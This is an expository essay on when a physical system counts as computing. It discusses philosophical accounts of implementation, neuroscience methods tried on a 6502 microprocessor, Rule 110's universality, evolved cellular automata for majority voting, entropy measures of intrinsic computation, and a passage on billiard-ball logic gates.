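
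Piccinini would look at what the device is connected to. On his account, a system's surroundings can help fix what it computes, but only the immediate surroundings, which for a nervous system end at the sense receptors and muscle fibres. If several functions are still possible, he says, the system usually performs its "maximal task", the one that exploits every distinct input and output. By that rule, the device is a three-valued gate rather than an AND or OR gate. Anderson and Piccinini's later condition of equal informativeness seems to support the same conclusion. On the OR reading, one can infer that both inputs were 1 from an output of 5.5 V, but not from an output of 1 alone.

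Fresco and colleagues object that the arm moves through the same angles whichever function one has in mind, so the motor's behavior can't distinguish between the functions. They also doubt that systems always perform their maximal task, though they grant that an engineer who built a system that didn't might be wasting money. They propose looking instead at what the arm is for. Suppose it raises a barrier, and a car can pass once the arm is above 45 degrees. Medium and high outputs then have the same effect, and the device serves as an OR gate. If the arm has to tip a bucket that empties only past 90 degrees, the device serves as an AND gate.

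Shagrir (2020), in *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, argues that what a system's states represent plays an essential part in determining what it computes. Some systems implement several automata at once, in the same place and even through the same physical properties, so something has to single out one of them. If medium and high voltages both represent smoke in a room, for instance, the device computes whether there is smoke in either of two rooms, which is OR. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir presses the point against the philosopher Frances Egan, who holds that computational theories do not depend on what a system's states represent. Egan replied on The Brains Blog, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. She accepts that outside facts affect how the system reacts, but says that these are facts about causes, such as how a difference in voltage at a sensor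 changes behaviour. In her view, an observer may add a story about representation, but it does not explain the behaviour or fix what the device computes.

Others think there is nothing to settle. Chalmers already accepted that a complex system implements many automata, and on that view the device computes all three functions whenever it runs. According to Fresco and colleagues, Joe Dewhurst and some other mechanists deny that the environment helps determine which computation a system performs. For them, whether to call the device AND or OR is not a question about its computational identity.

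Separating claims about capacity, performance and use removes much of this dispute. The device has the capacity for all three functions and performs them at the same time. The functions differ in what depends on them, which an experimenter can find out without knowing what the voltages mean. The experimenter changes the output from medium to high, then from low to medium, and watches the rest of the system. With the barrier in place, only the change from low to medium affects the cars, so the OR result is the one in use. Shagrir could reply that explaining why the barrier is there requires mentioning what the voltages represent. That may be true, but the experiment does not need that explanation.

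### How far out to look for a user

The barrier is far from the gate. Three accounts of physical computation disagree on whether facts about such distant objects matter, and on machines that are idle, misused or ignored.

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism that has the function of manipulating digits according to a rule. A digit is any type of state that the mechanism can distinguish from others, whatever it may represent. A function is what a thing is for. The heart makes a sound and pumps blood, but only pumping is its function. Piccinini said under *Does Every Physical System Compute?* that such functions serve the goals of organisms, so an artefact's function depends on its makers and users.

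Horsman and colleagues distinguish testing a machine from using it, and count only the second as computing. To test a new chip, an engineer works out 01 + 10 on paper, runs the chip and compares the two results. After enough agreement, a user can skip the paper and trust the chip with sums that nobody has checked. They call the user that does the encoding and decoding a computational entity. It need not be human or conscious, and whether one is present is a factual question. A cat that walked across a keyboard and happened to type a program for solving a differential equation would not qualify, because nothing else about cats suggests that they can encode one. Being human isn't sufficient either. The original "computers" were people who worked in groups, doing small repetitive sums without seeing the whole problem. Horsman and colleagues count them as parts of the machinery, and whoever set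 the problem and collected the result as the computational entity.

Dehghani and Caterina (2023), in *Physical Computing*, rewrote this theory in the language of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. They objected that the theory doesn't restrict how physical states represent abstract ones, and so risks the problem of Putnam's rock. This objection is a little harsh, because the theory requires a tested encoding and correct answers on untried inputs. Their own first definition was too strict. It required that decoding a physical state and encoding the result give back the same physical state, but 0.3 V decodes as 0, and encoding a 0 may produce 0.2 V. They then allowed a looser match.

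In both versions, something outside the system chooses which operation comes next. Dehghani's closure criterion of July 2026 brings that choice inside:

*x*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *F*<sub>*C*(*y*<sub>*n*</sub>)</sub>(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>*n*</sub> is the complete physical state at step *n*, and *y*<sub>*n*</sub> is the part of that state used as a readout. The map *C* assigns an operation to each readout, and *F* with that operation as its subscript is the physical process that carries it out. In a microprocessor, *y*<sub>*n*</sub> is the instruction currently in the decoder, and *C* is the wiring that makes one instruction switch on the adder and another send a value to memory. A system meets the criterion if its own state determines the next operation through such a map and its steps follow an abstract rule. A single AND gate does not meet it because it always performs the same operation.

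None of these authors built an account around neglected machines, but the accounts have consequences for them.

| | Idle, checking for a key press | Switched off and holding a door | Running, with nobody to read the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic account | Computes, though only the checking routine | A computing system that is not computing | Computes |
| Abstraction/representation theory | Not computing for a user until someone encodes a problem | Not computing | Not computing |
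| Closure criterion | Computes autonomously, but trivially | Not computing | Computes autonomously |

A switched-off computer used as a doorstop is not computing on any of the accounts, because nothing in it is changing state by rule. The accounts differ only over what to call it. On the mechanistic account it is still a computing system, much as a stopped watch is still for telling the time, while on the theory of Horsman and colleagues it is at most a potential computer. Holding the door open makes no difference, since a computer that does so while processing the payroll is still computing and also serves as a weight.

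The processor of a simple idle computer may be running a short loop that repeatedly checks whether anyone has pressed a key. Dehghani addresses a similar case, a controller that only switches back and forth between two operations. He says it would satisfy the closure criterion but compute nothing of interest, because closure concerns what selects the operations and does not measure computing power. Horsman and colleagues could also treat the rest of the machine as the loop's user, as they later did with the thermostat and its heater.

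The accounts disagree most about the unread computer. Horsman and colleagues hold that it is not computing, just as the calculator in the bag was not. Suppose a machine finishes a calculation at three in the morning and saves the answer. Oddly, on their account, whether it was computing at three depends on whether anyone opens the file at eight. Their comparison with unread hieroglyphs seems right for communication, but less so for a machine whose every step followed from the one before.

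Both sides are partly right, because a single run produces many results. Imagine a program that searches for prime numbers and writes them to a file. To test 91, it divides by 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn, using each remainder to decide whether to try the next divisor or move to the next number. The machine's later behaviour depends on those remainders, so it uses them even if no one is present. If nobody ever opens the file, nothing depends on the finished list. The closure criterion identifies a machine's use of its own results, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone uses the output. A pocket calculator looks less autonomous than the idle loop because a person selects each operation, yet a shop may depend on it all day.

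Applying each account to a cell or a brain requires facts that nobody has in advance. The mechanistic account requires knowing what the parts are for, and abstraction/representation theory requires identifying something that encodes and decodes. Dehghani says that his criterion sets conditions but gives no automatic procedure for finding the right grouping of states, and that the relevant variables may be hard to measure in high-dimensional biological systems.

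### Neuroscience on a known chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a chip as if it were an animal, to test how well an investigator could find these things without a circuit diagram. They chose the MOS 6502. This chip and a nearly identical variant ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had already stripped the casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the chip through a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 switching transistors. The resulting simulation shows the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

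Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play, so the chip only started the games up. The analysis would have succeeded if it had recovered something like what a student of electrical engineering learns. The student learns that the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then changes a value in one of its registers (small internal stores) or exchanges a value with the outside. The student also learns that adders do the arithmetic, and that they consist of gates, which consist of transistors.

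Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by studying what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip by disabling each transistor in turn and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to draw a first frame | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip, so one of them must be slightly off. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some of the 186 are *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, which aren't specific to any game, and the pattern would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

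For the 1,565 transistors, "no effect" means only that one kind of damage did not affect how these games started up. The experiment forced each transistor's input high, which kept it on, although the paper calls this removing the transistor. A transistor that has to be on at every important moment would show no effect in this test, even if the chip needed it. Others may belong to circuits that these games do not use while starting up.

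The remaining methods found plenty of structure, much of it similar to findings from real brains. One compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, as physiologists compare a nerve cell's firing with what an animal sees. The activity of a few transistors was strongly tied to particular brightnesses, but none of the five shown in the paper directly helped set a pixel's brightness. Averaging activity over regions of the chip gave rhythms with a spread of frequencies like that of brain recordings, but these were a by-product of the computation and revealed little about the flow of information. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections found several "types", including some that hold values from one clock tick to the next, although the chip physically has only one type of transistor.

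Granger causality did somewhat better. This statistical method tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another signal beyond what that signal's own past predicts. It correctly showed the decoder influencing the status bits and the registers influencing the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it falsely indicated an influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of them matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. These signals are real and important, but finding them did not reveal the cycle of fetching and decoding.

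So the methods identified parts that the chip's behaviour depends on and real signals in the chip. They did not identify the adders, show that the registers store numbers, or show that a stored instruction selects the next operation. The closure criterion requires the last of these, so these results alone cannot show whether the 6502 meets it.

In a system that nobody designed, use will be harder to establish than dependence. The damage experiments show that starting at least one of the games depends on 1,946 transistors, but establishing use requires showing that later behaviour depends on the *result* of a particular computation. Jamming a transistor damages the machinery that produces results. A better experiment would change one result and leave the machinery alone, for example by making an adder deliver 13 instead of 12, and then check that everything afterwards happens as it would have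 with a true 13. To do this, an investigator would first have to find the adder and work out how its voltages represent numbers.

Jonas and Kording similarly write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. They add that damaging the chip would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code was running, or had made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. They accept that a brain differs from a processor in many ways, including being noisy, partly analog and massively parallel, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

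### Replies and further tests

The study provided data to support an older criticism. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagined a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out those with faulty displays, and finds that they all have damage to the video card. She learns that the card is necessary for the display but still doesn't know how the computer works. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming, quoted in an NOI Group post on the study, recalled being warned as a student that if removing part of a radio makes it whistle, it doesn't follow that the part was there to stop the whistling.

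The Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, the Chicago rehabilitation hospital where Kording worked, noted that chips and organisms differ in ways that could restrict the findings, and that the pair did not try every existing method. One important difference is redundancy. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), a paper on language models, reports that disabling a single unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words had almost no effect on the network's predictions. Training had spread the distinction over many units, so none of them was necessary. The paper recommends removing the feature from all of those units at once. Brains may well be more like this network than like the 6502, in which case damaging one part at a time would understate what the system uses.

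Several groups have taken up the proposal to test methods on systems whose workings are already known. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) accepts the verdict on the chip and recommends such tests for tinnitus research. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) suggests testing methods on artificial networks and grades the results on four levels. The lowest level is for results that nobody can interpret, the second for results that offer some intuition, the third for results clear enough to guide a new experiment, and the highest for results that the new experiment confirms. Most of Jonas and Kording's results would fall on the second level. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes experiments that disable several elements of a simulated network together, which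 can reveal parts that back each other up. Carboncopies, a group that works on brain emulation, generates synthetic brains with known wiring so that researchers can check their reconstructions against it.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (July 2026), a reply, questions whether better methods alone will be enough. It argues that the study of the 6502 had all the data anyone could want but lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which computational roles. It adds that researchers who try to explain artificial neural networks are repeating the mistake, and it includes activation patching among their methods. In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal value from one run of a network into another and observes whether the output changes. The criticism fits methods that only record correlations, but it fits activation patching less well, because that technique alters an intermediate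 result and leaves the machinery intact, as the experiment with the adder would. The researcher still needs some prior idea of where the network keeps its results to choose which value to copy.

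## Cellular automata: Rule 110 and grids evolved for a task

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton that can run any program, given enough room, even though it has no wiring designed for that purpose, as a microprocessor does. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at the same time, each by the same rule applied to itself and its neighbours. In Rule 110 the grid is a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of the cells to its left and right. Three cells can hold eight patterns, so the whole rule can be written in eight lines.

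| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | Cell's next value |
|---|---|
| 111 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 |

From top to bottom, the right-hand column reads 01101110, which is 110 in binary. There are 256 tables of this kind, all numbered in the same way. Under Rule 110, a cell at 0 copies its right-hand neighbour, and a cell at 1 stays at 1 unless both its neighbours are also 1. Starting from a single 1 with only 0s on either side, the row develops like this:

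| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000001 |
| 1 | 00000011 |
| 2 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001101 |
| 4 | 00011111 |
| 5 | 00110001 |
| 6 | 01110011 |
| 7 | 11010111 |

At step 3, for example, the middle 1 of the three turns to 0 because it has a 1 on each side, and the 0 to their left turns to 1 because the cell on its right is 1. Over hundreds of steps, a random row develops a repeating background crossed by gliders, which are small patterns that keep their shape as they move. When gliders collide, they may pass through each other, destroy each other or produce new ones. Stephen Wolfram, who devised the numbering, conjectured from this behaviour that Rule 110 was universal. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004.

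### A tag system made of collisions

Cook showed that gliders can simulate a cyclic tag system, a simpler device than a Turing machine, and that a cyclic tag system can simulate a Turing machine. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) retells the proof and supplies details that Cook left out.

A cyclic tag system has a row of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of words that it takes in rotation. At each step it removes the first letter of the row. If that letter was Y, it adds the current word to the end of the row, and if the letter was N, it adds nothing. Then it moves on to the next word. With the list YYY, N and a row consisting of a single Y, the first five steps are:

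| Step | Current word | Row before | Row after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YYY | Y | YYY |
| 2 | N | YYY | YYN |
| 3 | YYY | YYN | YNYYY |
| 4 | N | YNYYY | NYYYN |
| 5 | YYY | NYYYN | YYYN |

Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found an efficient way for a tag system to simulate a Turing machine, using an intermediate Turing machine with a circular tape and a head that moves only clockwise. A move to the right is one clockwise step. A move to the left takes a whole lap, during which the machine shifts every symbol one place clockwise. This one-way motion suits a tag system, which reads at one end of its string and writes at the other.

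The tag system stores the machine's internal condition as a delay. Its row contains a string of letters whose length depends on the condition, and removing each letter advances the list by one word. That length therefore determines which words are current when the tag system reaches the next tape symbol, and those words supply the right new symbol and condition. Cook's original method made the simulation exponentially slower than the machine being simulated. Neary and Woods reduced the slowdown to polynomial.

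In Rule 110, stationary gliders in the middle of the grid encode the tag system's row in reverse order, with the first letter on the right. An endless stream of gliders arrives from the right, moving four cells every 15 steps, and encodes the list of words over and over. A group of gliders called a leader precedes each word. When a leader hits the first letter, the collision destroys the letter. If the letter was N, the collision also produces a pattern that erases the word behind the leader. If it was Y, the collision turns the word into moving data, which passes through the other stationary letters without changing them. Gliders called ossifiers arrive from the left, meet the moving data beyond the last letter, and turn it into new stationary letters. The word is then at the end of the row, as the tag system requires.

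If an ossifier reaches a stationary letter before it meets any moving data, both vanish and the computation fails. Cook's formula for a safe gap between groups of ossifiers counts 76 blocks of plain background for every Y in the list, 80 for every N, 60 for every word and 43 for every empty slot. A list with the words Y and N, once padded to the twelve slots that the construction requires, needs gaps of 1,506 blocks. When Cotler and colleagues programmed the construction, they found that Cook's published pieces seemed to fail when two empty slots were adjacent, and they had to add a second kind of short leader.

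### Where the computing happens

Such an elaborate starting row again raises the worry that the encoding performs the computation, not the system. Cotler and colleagues illustrate this with two trivial automata. One leaves the starting tape untouched and adds a single 1 to a growing line at every step. A decoder that counts the 1s, then runs a universal Turing machine for that many steps, will always give the right answer. The other automaton only shifts its row to the left, and an encoder writes out every future stage of the computation in advance. To exclude both, Cotler and colleagues limit how long encoding and decoding may take relative to the length of the tape. They also require the row to consist of simple repeating patterns outside some finite region.

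Rule 110 meets these conditions. Encoding the tag system's row takes time proportional to its length, and decoding takes at most time proportional to the square of its length. The whole translation, including the Turing machine, takes polynomial time.

The decoder runs Rule 110 forward until all the moving data has turned into stationary letters, so it does some of the computing itself. The collisions before decoding do the rest, because the number of steps the decoder needs depends on the length of the row, not on how long the computation has been running. A row of a hundred letters takes about as long to decode after a billion steps as after a thousand.

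Cook's construction also has an endless supply of words coming from the right and ossifiers coming from the left, because it sets infinitely many cells to repeating patterns. Turing's machine, by contrast, starts on a tape that is blank apart from its input. A real row would be finite, so its supply of words would eventually run out, as a laptop's memory does.

### Two kinds of universality

Cotler and colleagues call an automaton *locally universal* if it can run a universal Turing machine inside a region that grows only as the machine uses more tape. They call it *globally universal* if it can simulate every other automaton with the same number of dimensions across the whole infinite grid, using a fixed block of its own cells to represent each cell of the other. Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, is universal in both ways. Rule 110 is locally universal, but nobody knows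 whether it is globally universal.

Global universality implies local universality, since one of the automata to be imitated runs a Turing machine, but the reverse does not hold. Some reversible automata, in which every arrangement of the cells has exactly one predecessor, are locally universal, but no reversible automaton can imitate the automaton that turns every cell to 0 in a single step. Suppose one could, and it started from the encoding of a repeating pattern that contained some 1s. Only finitely many patterns repeat at the same intervals, so a reversible automaton must eventually return to the one it started from. Decoding it then would give the 1s again, when the imitated automaton should contain only 0s.

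The distinction also matters for self-reproduction, which people have associated with universality. Cotler and colleagues prove that every globally universal automaton can contain things that reproduce, but that some locally universal ones cannot. An early example of a pattern with both capacities is the one John von Neumann designed in the 1940s, for an automaton with 29 states per cell, which could carry out any computation and also build a copy of itself.

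Their counterexample is a row of cells, each of which holds a tape symbol and may also hold the head of a Turing machine. With one head, the row is a universal Turing machine. With several heads, any head that comes next to another stops for good. Each head also leaves an arrow on every cell it departs from, and a head stops if it is about to enter a cell with an arrow that only another head could have left, so no head ever reaches the cell where its neighbour started, and no new heads appear.

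Therefore, no pattern that goes through at least two different states can multiply without limit. A program on this tape can still print its own code, as programs in any universal language can, but the copy does nothing because there is no head to run it. So a proof of local universality establishes which functions a system could compute, but it may establish little else about what can happen in that system.

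### Special starts and ordinary ones

Eleven years before Cook published his proof, Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) considered what such a result would tell a scientist. In *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, they distinguished three meanings of "computation" in cellular automata. In the *useful* sense, the rule is the program, the starting row is the input and a later row is the output, as in image processing. In the *universal* sense, some special starting row makes the automaton behave like a programmable computer. In the *intrinsic* sense, an investigator measures how the automaton's behaviour stores, transmits and produces information, without assuming it has a task.

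Universal computation in this sense is a claim about capacity. Mitchell and colleagues thought it was of limited interest for natural processes such as turbulence. They argued that a process's ability to compute anything in principle hardly matters if it depends on a specially engineered initial state that is extremely unlikely to occur naturally. They noted that some psychologists had said the same about proofs that neural networks can be universal. Engineers would gain little from it either, since programming the Game of Life to simulate a face-recognition computer would be an absurdly inefficient way to recognise faces.

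If coin flips set the cells in a row, the chance that 100 specified cells all have the right values is about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, and Cook's construction needs many more than 100. This estimate is crude, because many different starts might work and natural systems do not set their states by coin flips. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) describes a case in which random starts do surprisingly well. Noronha repeated rules 36, 37 and 5 along a row, so that every third cell followed the same rule. Any one of these rules alone leaves a row frozen or blinking. In the mixture, if the three-cell block 100 stands for 0 and the block 000 stands for 1, three steps exactly match one step of Rule 110.

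From a random start, about 91% to 100% of Noronha's simulated rows, depending on their length, settled into these blocks and then followed Rule 110. Rule 110 is universal, but the rows did not settle into a program for it. The random start determined the 0s and 1s that the blocks represented, and nothing suggests that these included Cook's leaders and ossifiers. The arrangement is also sensitive to noise. Noronha estimates that 1,000 blocks stay synchronized only if each cell flips by accident less than about once in six million steps.

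The argument about special starts is weaker for living things, because an organism inherits an elaborate state that natural selection has had a very long time to shape, rather than starting from a random one. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that evolution often favours universality and thought that much more modest abilities probably matter more. Anyone who claims that a natural system performs universal computation still has to show where its special start comes from.

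### Evolving a majority vote

The main experiment in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* concerns useful computation. The task was to determine whether a ring of 149 cells started with more 1s or more 0s. If there were more 1s, every cell should end at 1, and otherwise at 0. Each cell's next state depended on its own state and those of three neighbours on each side. These seven cells can hold 128 patterns, so a rule was a table of 128 bits, and there were 2<sup>128</sup> possible rules.

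Counting the whole ring would make the task easy, but each cell's update depends on at most seven values, so a successful rule has to carry information over long distances. A rule that gives each cell the majority value among itself and its two nearest neighbours fails because two adjacent cells with the same value never change, and the ring usually freezes into stripes of 1s and 0s.

Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had already invented a rule that does this fairly well, although they devised it to study computing that withstands errors. A cell at 0 takes the majority value among itself, its nearest left-hand neighbour and the third cell to its left. A cell at 1 does the same with the corresponding cells to its right. A lone 1 among 0s then disappears in one step, as does a lone 0 among 1s. Where the two values are evenly mixed, a checkerboard pattern can spread until it meets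 regions with a clearer majority.

Mitchell and colleagues used artificial evolution to search for an equally good rule. Each of their 30 runs began with 100 random tables. In every generation, they tested each table on 300 starting rows and scored it by the fraction of cells that ended with the correct value. They kept the best 50 tables and made 50 new ones by splicing pairs of tables together and flipping a few bits.

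After 100 generations, the best rules scored about 0.95, while the rule of Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin scored about 0.98. Continuing 16 of the runs to 300 generations did not significantly improve the scores. The best rules scored about the same when a row counted as correct only if every cell was right.

A typical successful rule turned the whole ring to 0 unless it contained a large enough block of 1s, which the rule then expanded to fill the ring. Other rules did the same with 0s and 1s swapped. This works because a ring with mostly 1s probably has a large block of them somewhere, but it can give the wrong answer because it relies on local evidence instead of counting the cells. The evolved rules did worse on rings of 599 and 999 cells, probably because a longer ring is more likely to contain a misleading block by chance. The hand-made rule did about as well on the larger rings as on the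 small one.

These rules perform a computation from a wide range of starting states, and showing this did not require proving that they are universal. Rule 110 is universal but fails the same task because it turns a ring of all 1s into all 0s in a single step, so it cannot hold all 1s, one of the two answers. Someone could use Cook's method to program it to find the majority, but it would then operate on an elaborate encoding of the ring rather than the ring itself.

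The evolved rules' measured performance depends on how the starting rows are chosen. Mitchell and colleagues used rows whose proportion of 1s was spread evenly from none to all, so most were easy to classify. If coin flips had set the cells, about two thirds of the rows would have contained between 46% and 54% 1s. The rules made most of their mistakes on rows with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and even the hand-made rule got about a fifth of the closest ones wrong. Noronha cites a 1995 proof by Mark Land and Richard Belew that no single two-state rule classifies every row correctly, though a combination of two rules, applied at different times, can.

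### The edge of chaos

Mitchell and colleagues had set out to repeat Norman Packard's experiment, which had seemed to support the idea that computation flourishes at the "edge of chaos". The idea came largely from Christopher Langton, who sorted rules by a number called λ (lambda). For a two-state automaton, λ is the fraction of entries in the rule's table that give 1. When λ is close to 0, almost every cell turns to 0 and the grid soon freezes. As λ rises towards a half, the average rule's behaviour changes from frozen patterns to repeating ones, then to long-lived complex patterns, and finally to apparent randomness. Above a half, the same stages occur in reverse.

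Langton reasoned that a system must both store and transmit information to compute. Frozen grids do not transmit it, and disordered ones do not seem to keep it, so the rules that can compute should lie near the transition between the two. Packard put the transitions for seven-cell neighbourhoods at λ values of roughly 0.25 and 0.80. He then evolved rules for the majority task and reported that they clustered around 0.24 and 0.83.

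Mitchell and colleagues found no rules in those regions. Their rules clustered around λ values of 0.43 and 0.57, and they argued that good rules for this task have to be near 0.5. Swapping every 0 and 1 on the ring reverses the correct answer, so a good table should treat the two values alike. A table with too many 0s will remove 1s from some rows in which 1s are in the majority, and may therefore give the wrong answer for those rows. The rule of Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin is not chaotic, although its λ is exactly 0.5, in the middle of the range where the average rule is chaotic.

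Part of the clustering arises because far more 128-bit tables have about 64 ones than have 32 or 100. When the researchers chose survivors at random instead of by score, the population still drifted most of the way to λ = 0.5 within ten generations. Selection explains why the rules then split into two groups on either side of 0.5. A rule that expands blocks of ones is safer with a low λ, because it is less likely to create such a block by accident.

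The experiment undermines Packard's evidence that evolution favours rules at the edge of chaos. It does not refute Langton's suggestion about universal computation, because the majority task has its own best value of λ, regardless of what holds for other computations. Mitchell and colleagues did not discover why Packard's results were so different. They could not obtain all his settings, and adding a mechanism similar to his to keep the population varied made little difference to where the rules gathered. They suspected that his program included something his paper had not described.

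A deeper problem is that λ describes an average. Rules with the same λ can behave very differently, especially in the middle of the range, so a rule's λ reveals little about what that rule can do.

### Measuring structure without a task

Intrinsic computation offers a way to compare systems without choosing a task or looking up their rules. Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield (2008), in *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation*, measure it with two numbers, both of which an investigator can estimate from a long record of a system's behaviour. The *entropy rate*, *h*, is the uncertainty that remains about the next symbol however much of the past one has seen. The *excess entropy*, **E**, is the amount of information that the past carries about the future. They define it as

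**E** = [*h*(1) − *h*] + [*h*(2) − *h*] + [*h*(3) − *h*] + …

where *h*(*L*) is the uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who has seen the previous *L* − 1 symbols.

If an observer knows that the sequence 010101… alternates but not which symbol comes first, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After seeing one symbol, the observer can predict all the rest. So *h*(1) is 1, all the later terms and *h* are 0, and **E** is 1 bit. With a fair coin, the uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit however many tosses the observer has seen, so every *h*(*L*) equals *h* and **E** is 0.

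| Sequence | Uncertainty per symbol (*h*) | Memory needed to predict it (**E**) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strictly alternating | 0 | 1 bit |
| Repeats every four symbols | 0 | 2 bits |
| A 0 and a coin flip, alternately | ½ bit | 1 bit |
| A fair coin every time | 1 bit | 0 |

In these examples, **E** is also the amount of memory the best possible predictor needs to keep its place in the sequence, although in general a predictor may need more. *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, a companion paper by Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, describes perfect randomness and simple repetition as equally simple statistically. The more complex processes combine stored patterns with randomness.

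Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, go further and construct the predictor. They group histories that lead to the same forecast. These groups are the states of a model called an ε-machine (epsilon-machine), which has two states for the alternating sequence and one for the coin. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, no smaller model predicts the process equally well. They call the approach computational because it shows how a process stores information and how time and new inputs transform that information.

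These measures give the edge of chaos a more limited role. Feldman and colleagues studied a simple formula with one adjustable setting that generates a sequence of numbers. As the setting increases, the sequence repeats every two steps, then every four, then every eight, and each doubling adds 1 bit to **E**. As the setting approaches the point where chaos begins, **E** grows without limit. But their survey of other systems, including models of magnets, found no general peak in **E** between order and disorder.

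Intrinsic measures can also reveal structure that other statistics miss. Mitchell and colleagues describe how James Hanson and Crutchfield's method of filtering out an automaton's regular or random-looking background sometimes exposes glider-like particles in a grid that had looked completely disordered. They add that such filtering could conceivably show that a seemingly chaotic automaton is running a universal computer.

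None of this shows that anything depends on the structure. The clock signal in the 6502 microprocessor alternates between high and low, so it scores 1 bit, and nearly everything else on the chip depends on it. If someone cut the wire carrying it to the rest of the chip, the signal would still alternate and score 1 bit, but the processor would stop. The score is calculated from the signal alone, so it doesn't measure use, which depends on what happens elsewhere when the signal changes.

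A low score does not rule out computation either. The digits of π pass the usual statistical tests of randomness, so a record of a program printing them would look much like a record of random digits, even though the program does a lot of arithmetic. Intrinsic measures are better suited to describing and comparing systems. Feldman and colleagues mention that similar measures have helped researchers distinguish brain scans of healthy people from those of people with the cortical thinning associated with Alzheimer's disease, and the researchers did not need to know what the brains were computing.

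### Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence

Wolfram drew a very different lesson from Rule 110. In a 2002 book, he proposed the principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. He reasoned that if a rule of eight lines is universal, universality should be common in nature, and the weather or a brain should be able to compute anything that a computer can. On this view, a natural process can be sophisticated without an engineered start, which is needed only to encode a problem that people care about.

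Cook's proof shows what Rule 110 does from a particular kind of starting configuration. It implies nothing about how sophisticated the rule's behaviour is from a random one, so it does not establish the principle. Even if the principle were true, it would concern capacity, not performance.

The principle is also hard to test. Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by appearance. Automata in the first class settle into a uniform state, those in the second settle into simple repetition, and those in the third look chaotic. In the fourth, "Class 4", localised patterns persist and interact. He expected Class 4 automata to be universal, but Mitchell and colleagues objected that he had not defined the class precisely enough for anyone to check this.

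Cotler and colleagues try to make the claim testable by asking what fraction of all automata are locally universal as the number of states or the size of the neighbourhood grows. The answer is unknown, but they think it plausible that the fraction is small, or even shrinks to zero, when only one of the two grows. They also point out that a reversible automaton never turns a random grid into an ordered one, so it doesn't produce the localised patterns that Class 4 automata are supposed to form out of disorder. Yet some reversible automata are universal.

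Wolfram also argued that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them or simulate them step by step. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that scientists can still hope to predict universal systems, because even Rule 110 has coarser descriptions that obey simpler, predictable rules. Noronha compares this result with the mixture of three rules, in which simple parts produce a more complex whole.

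A coarse description groups cells into blocks and gives each block a single value. It is acceptable if a simple rule predicts the blocks' later values from their present values alone, which is the condition Dehghani's equation expresses. For example, suppose a Rule 110 row is divided into blocks of five cells, and a block is marked 1 if it reads 01010 and 0 otherwise. Five neighbouring cells depend on seven cells at the previous step, and none of the 128 ways of filling those seven produces 01010, so the pattern can occur only in the starting row. From the first step on, every block is marked 0, whatever program the gliders are running.

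This description is predictable because it leaves out almost everything, including the program. Other coarse descriptions keep more and still allow prediction. A meteorologist who describes air by its temperature and pressure, ignoring individual molecules, can forecast tomorrow's weather fairly well. A proof that the atmosphere was universal would not make those forecasts less accurate.

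## Fluid flows and colliding balls

Rule 110 is digital because each of its cells is either 0 or 1. The positions and speeds of balls and fluids vary continuously, as voltages do, so any digital computation that uses them has to represent discrete states with continuous quantities. Mathematicians have found ways to do this with perfectly hard balls and idealised fluids.

### A gate made of two balls

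In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli published a design for a computer made of hard balls that roll without friction and bounce without losing energy. A ball at a given place and moment stands for 1, and an empty place stands for 0. Their gate is a crossing where two paths meet at right angles. A ball that arrives alone goes straight on, but two balls that arrive together collide, and each leaves on a new path.

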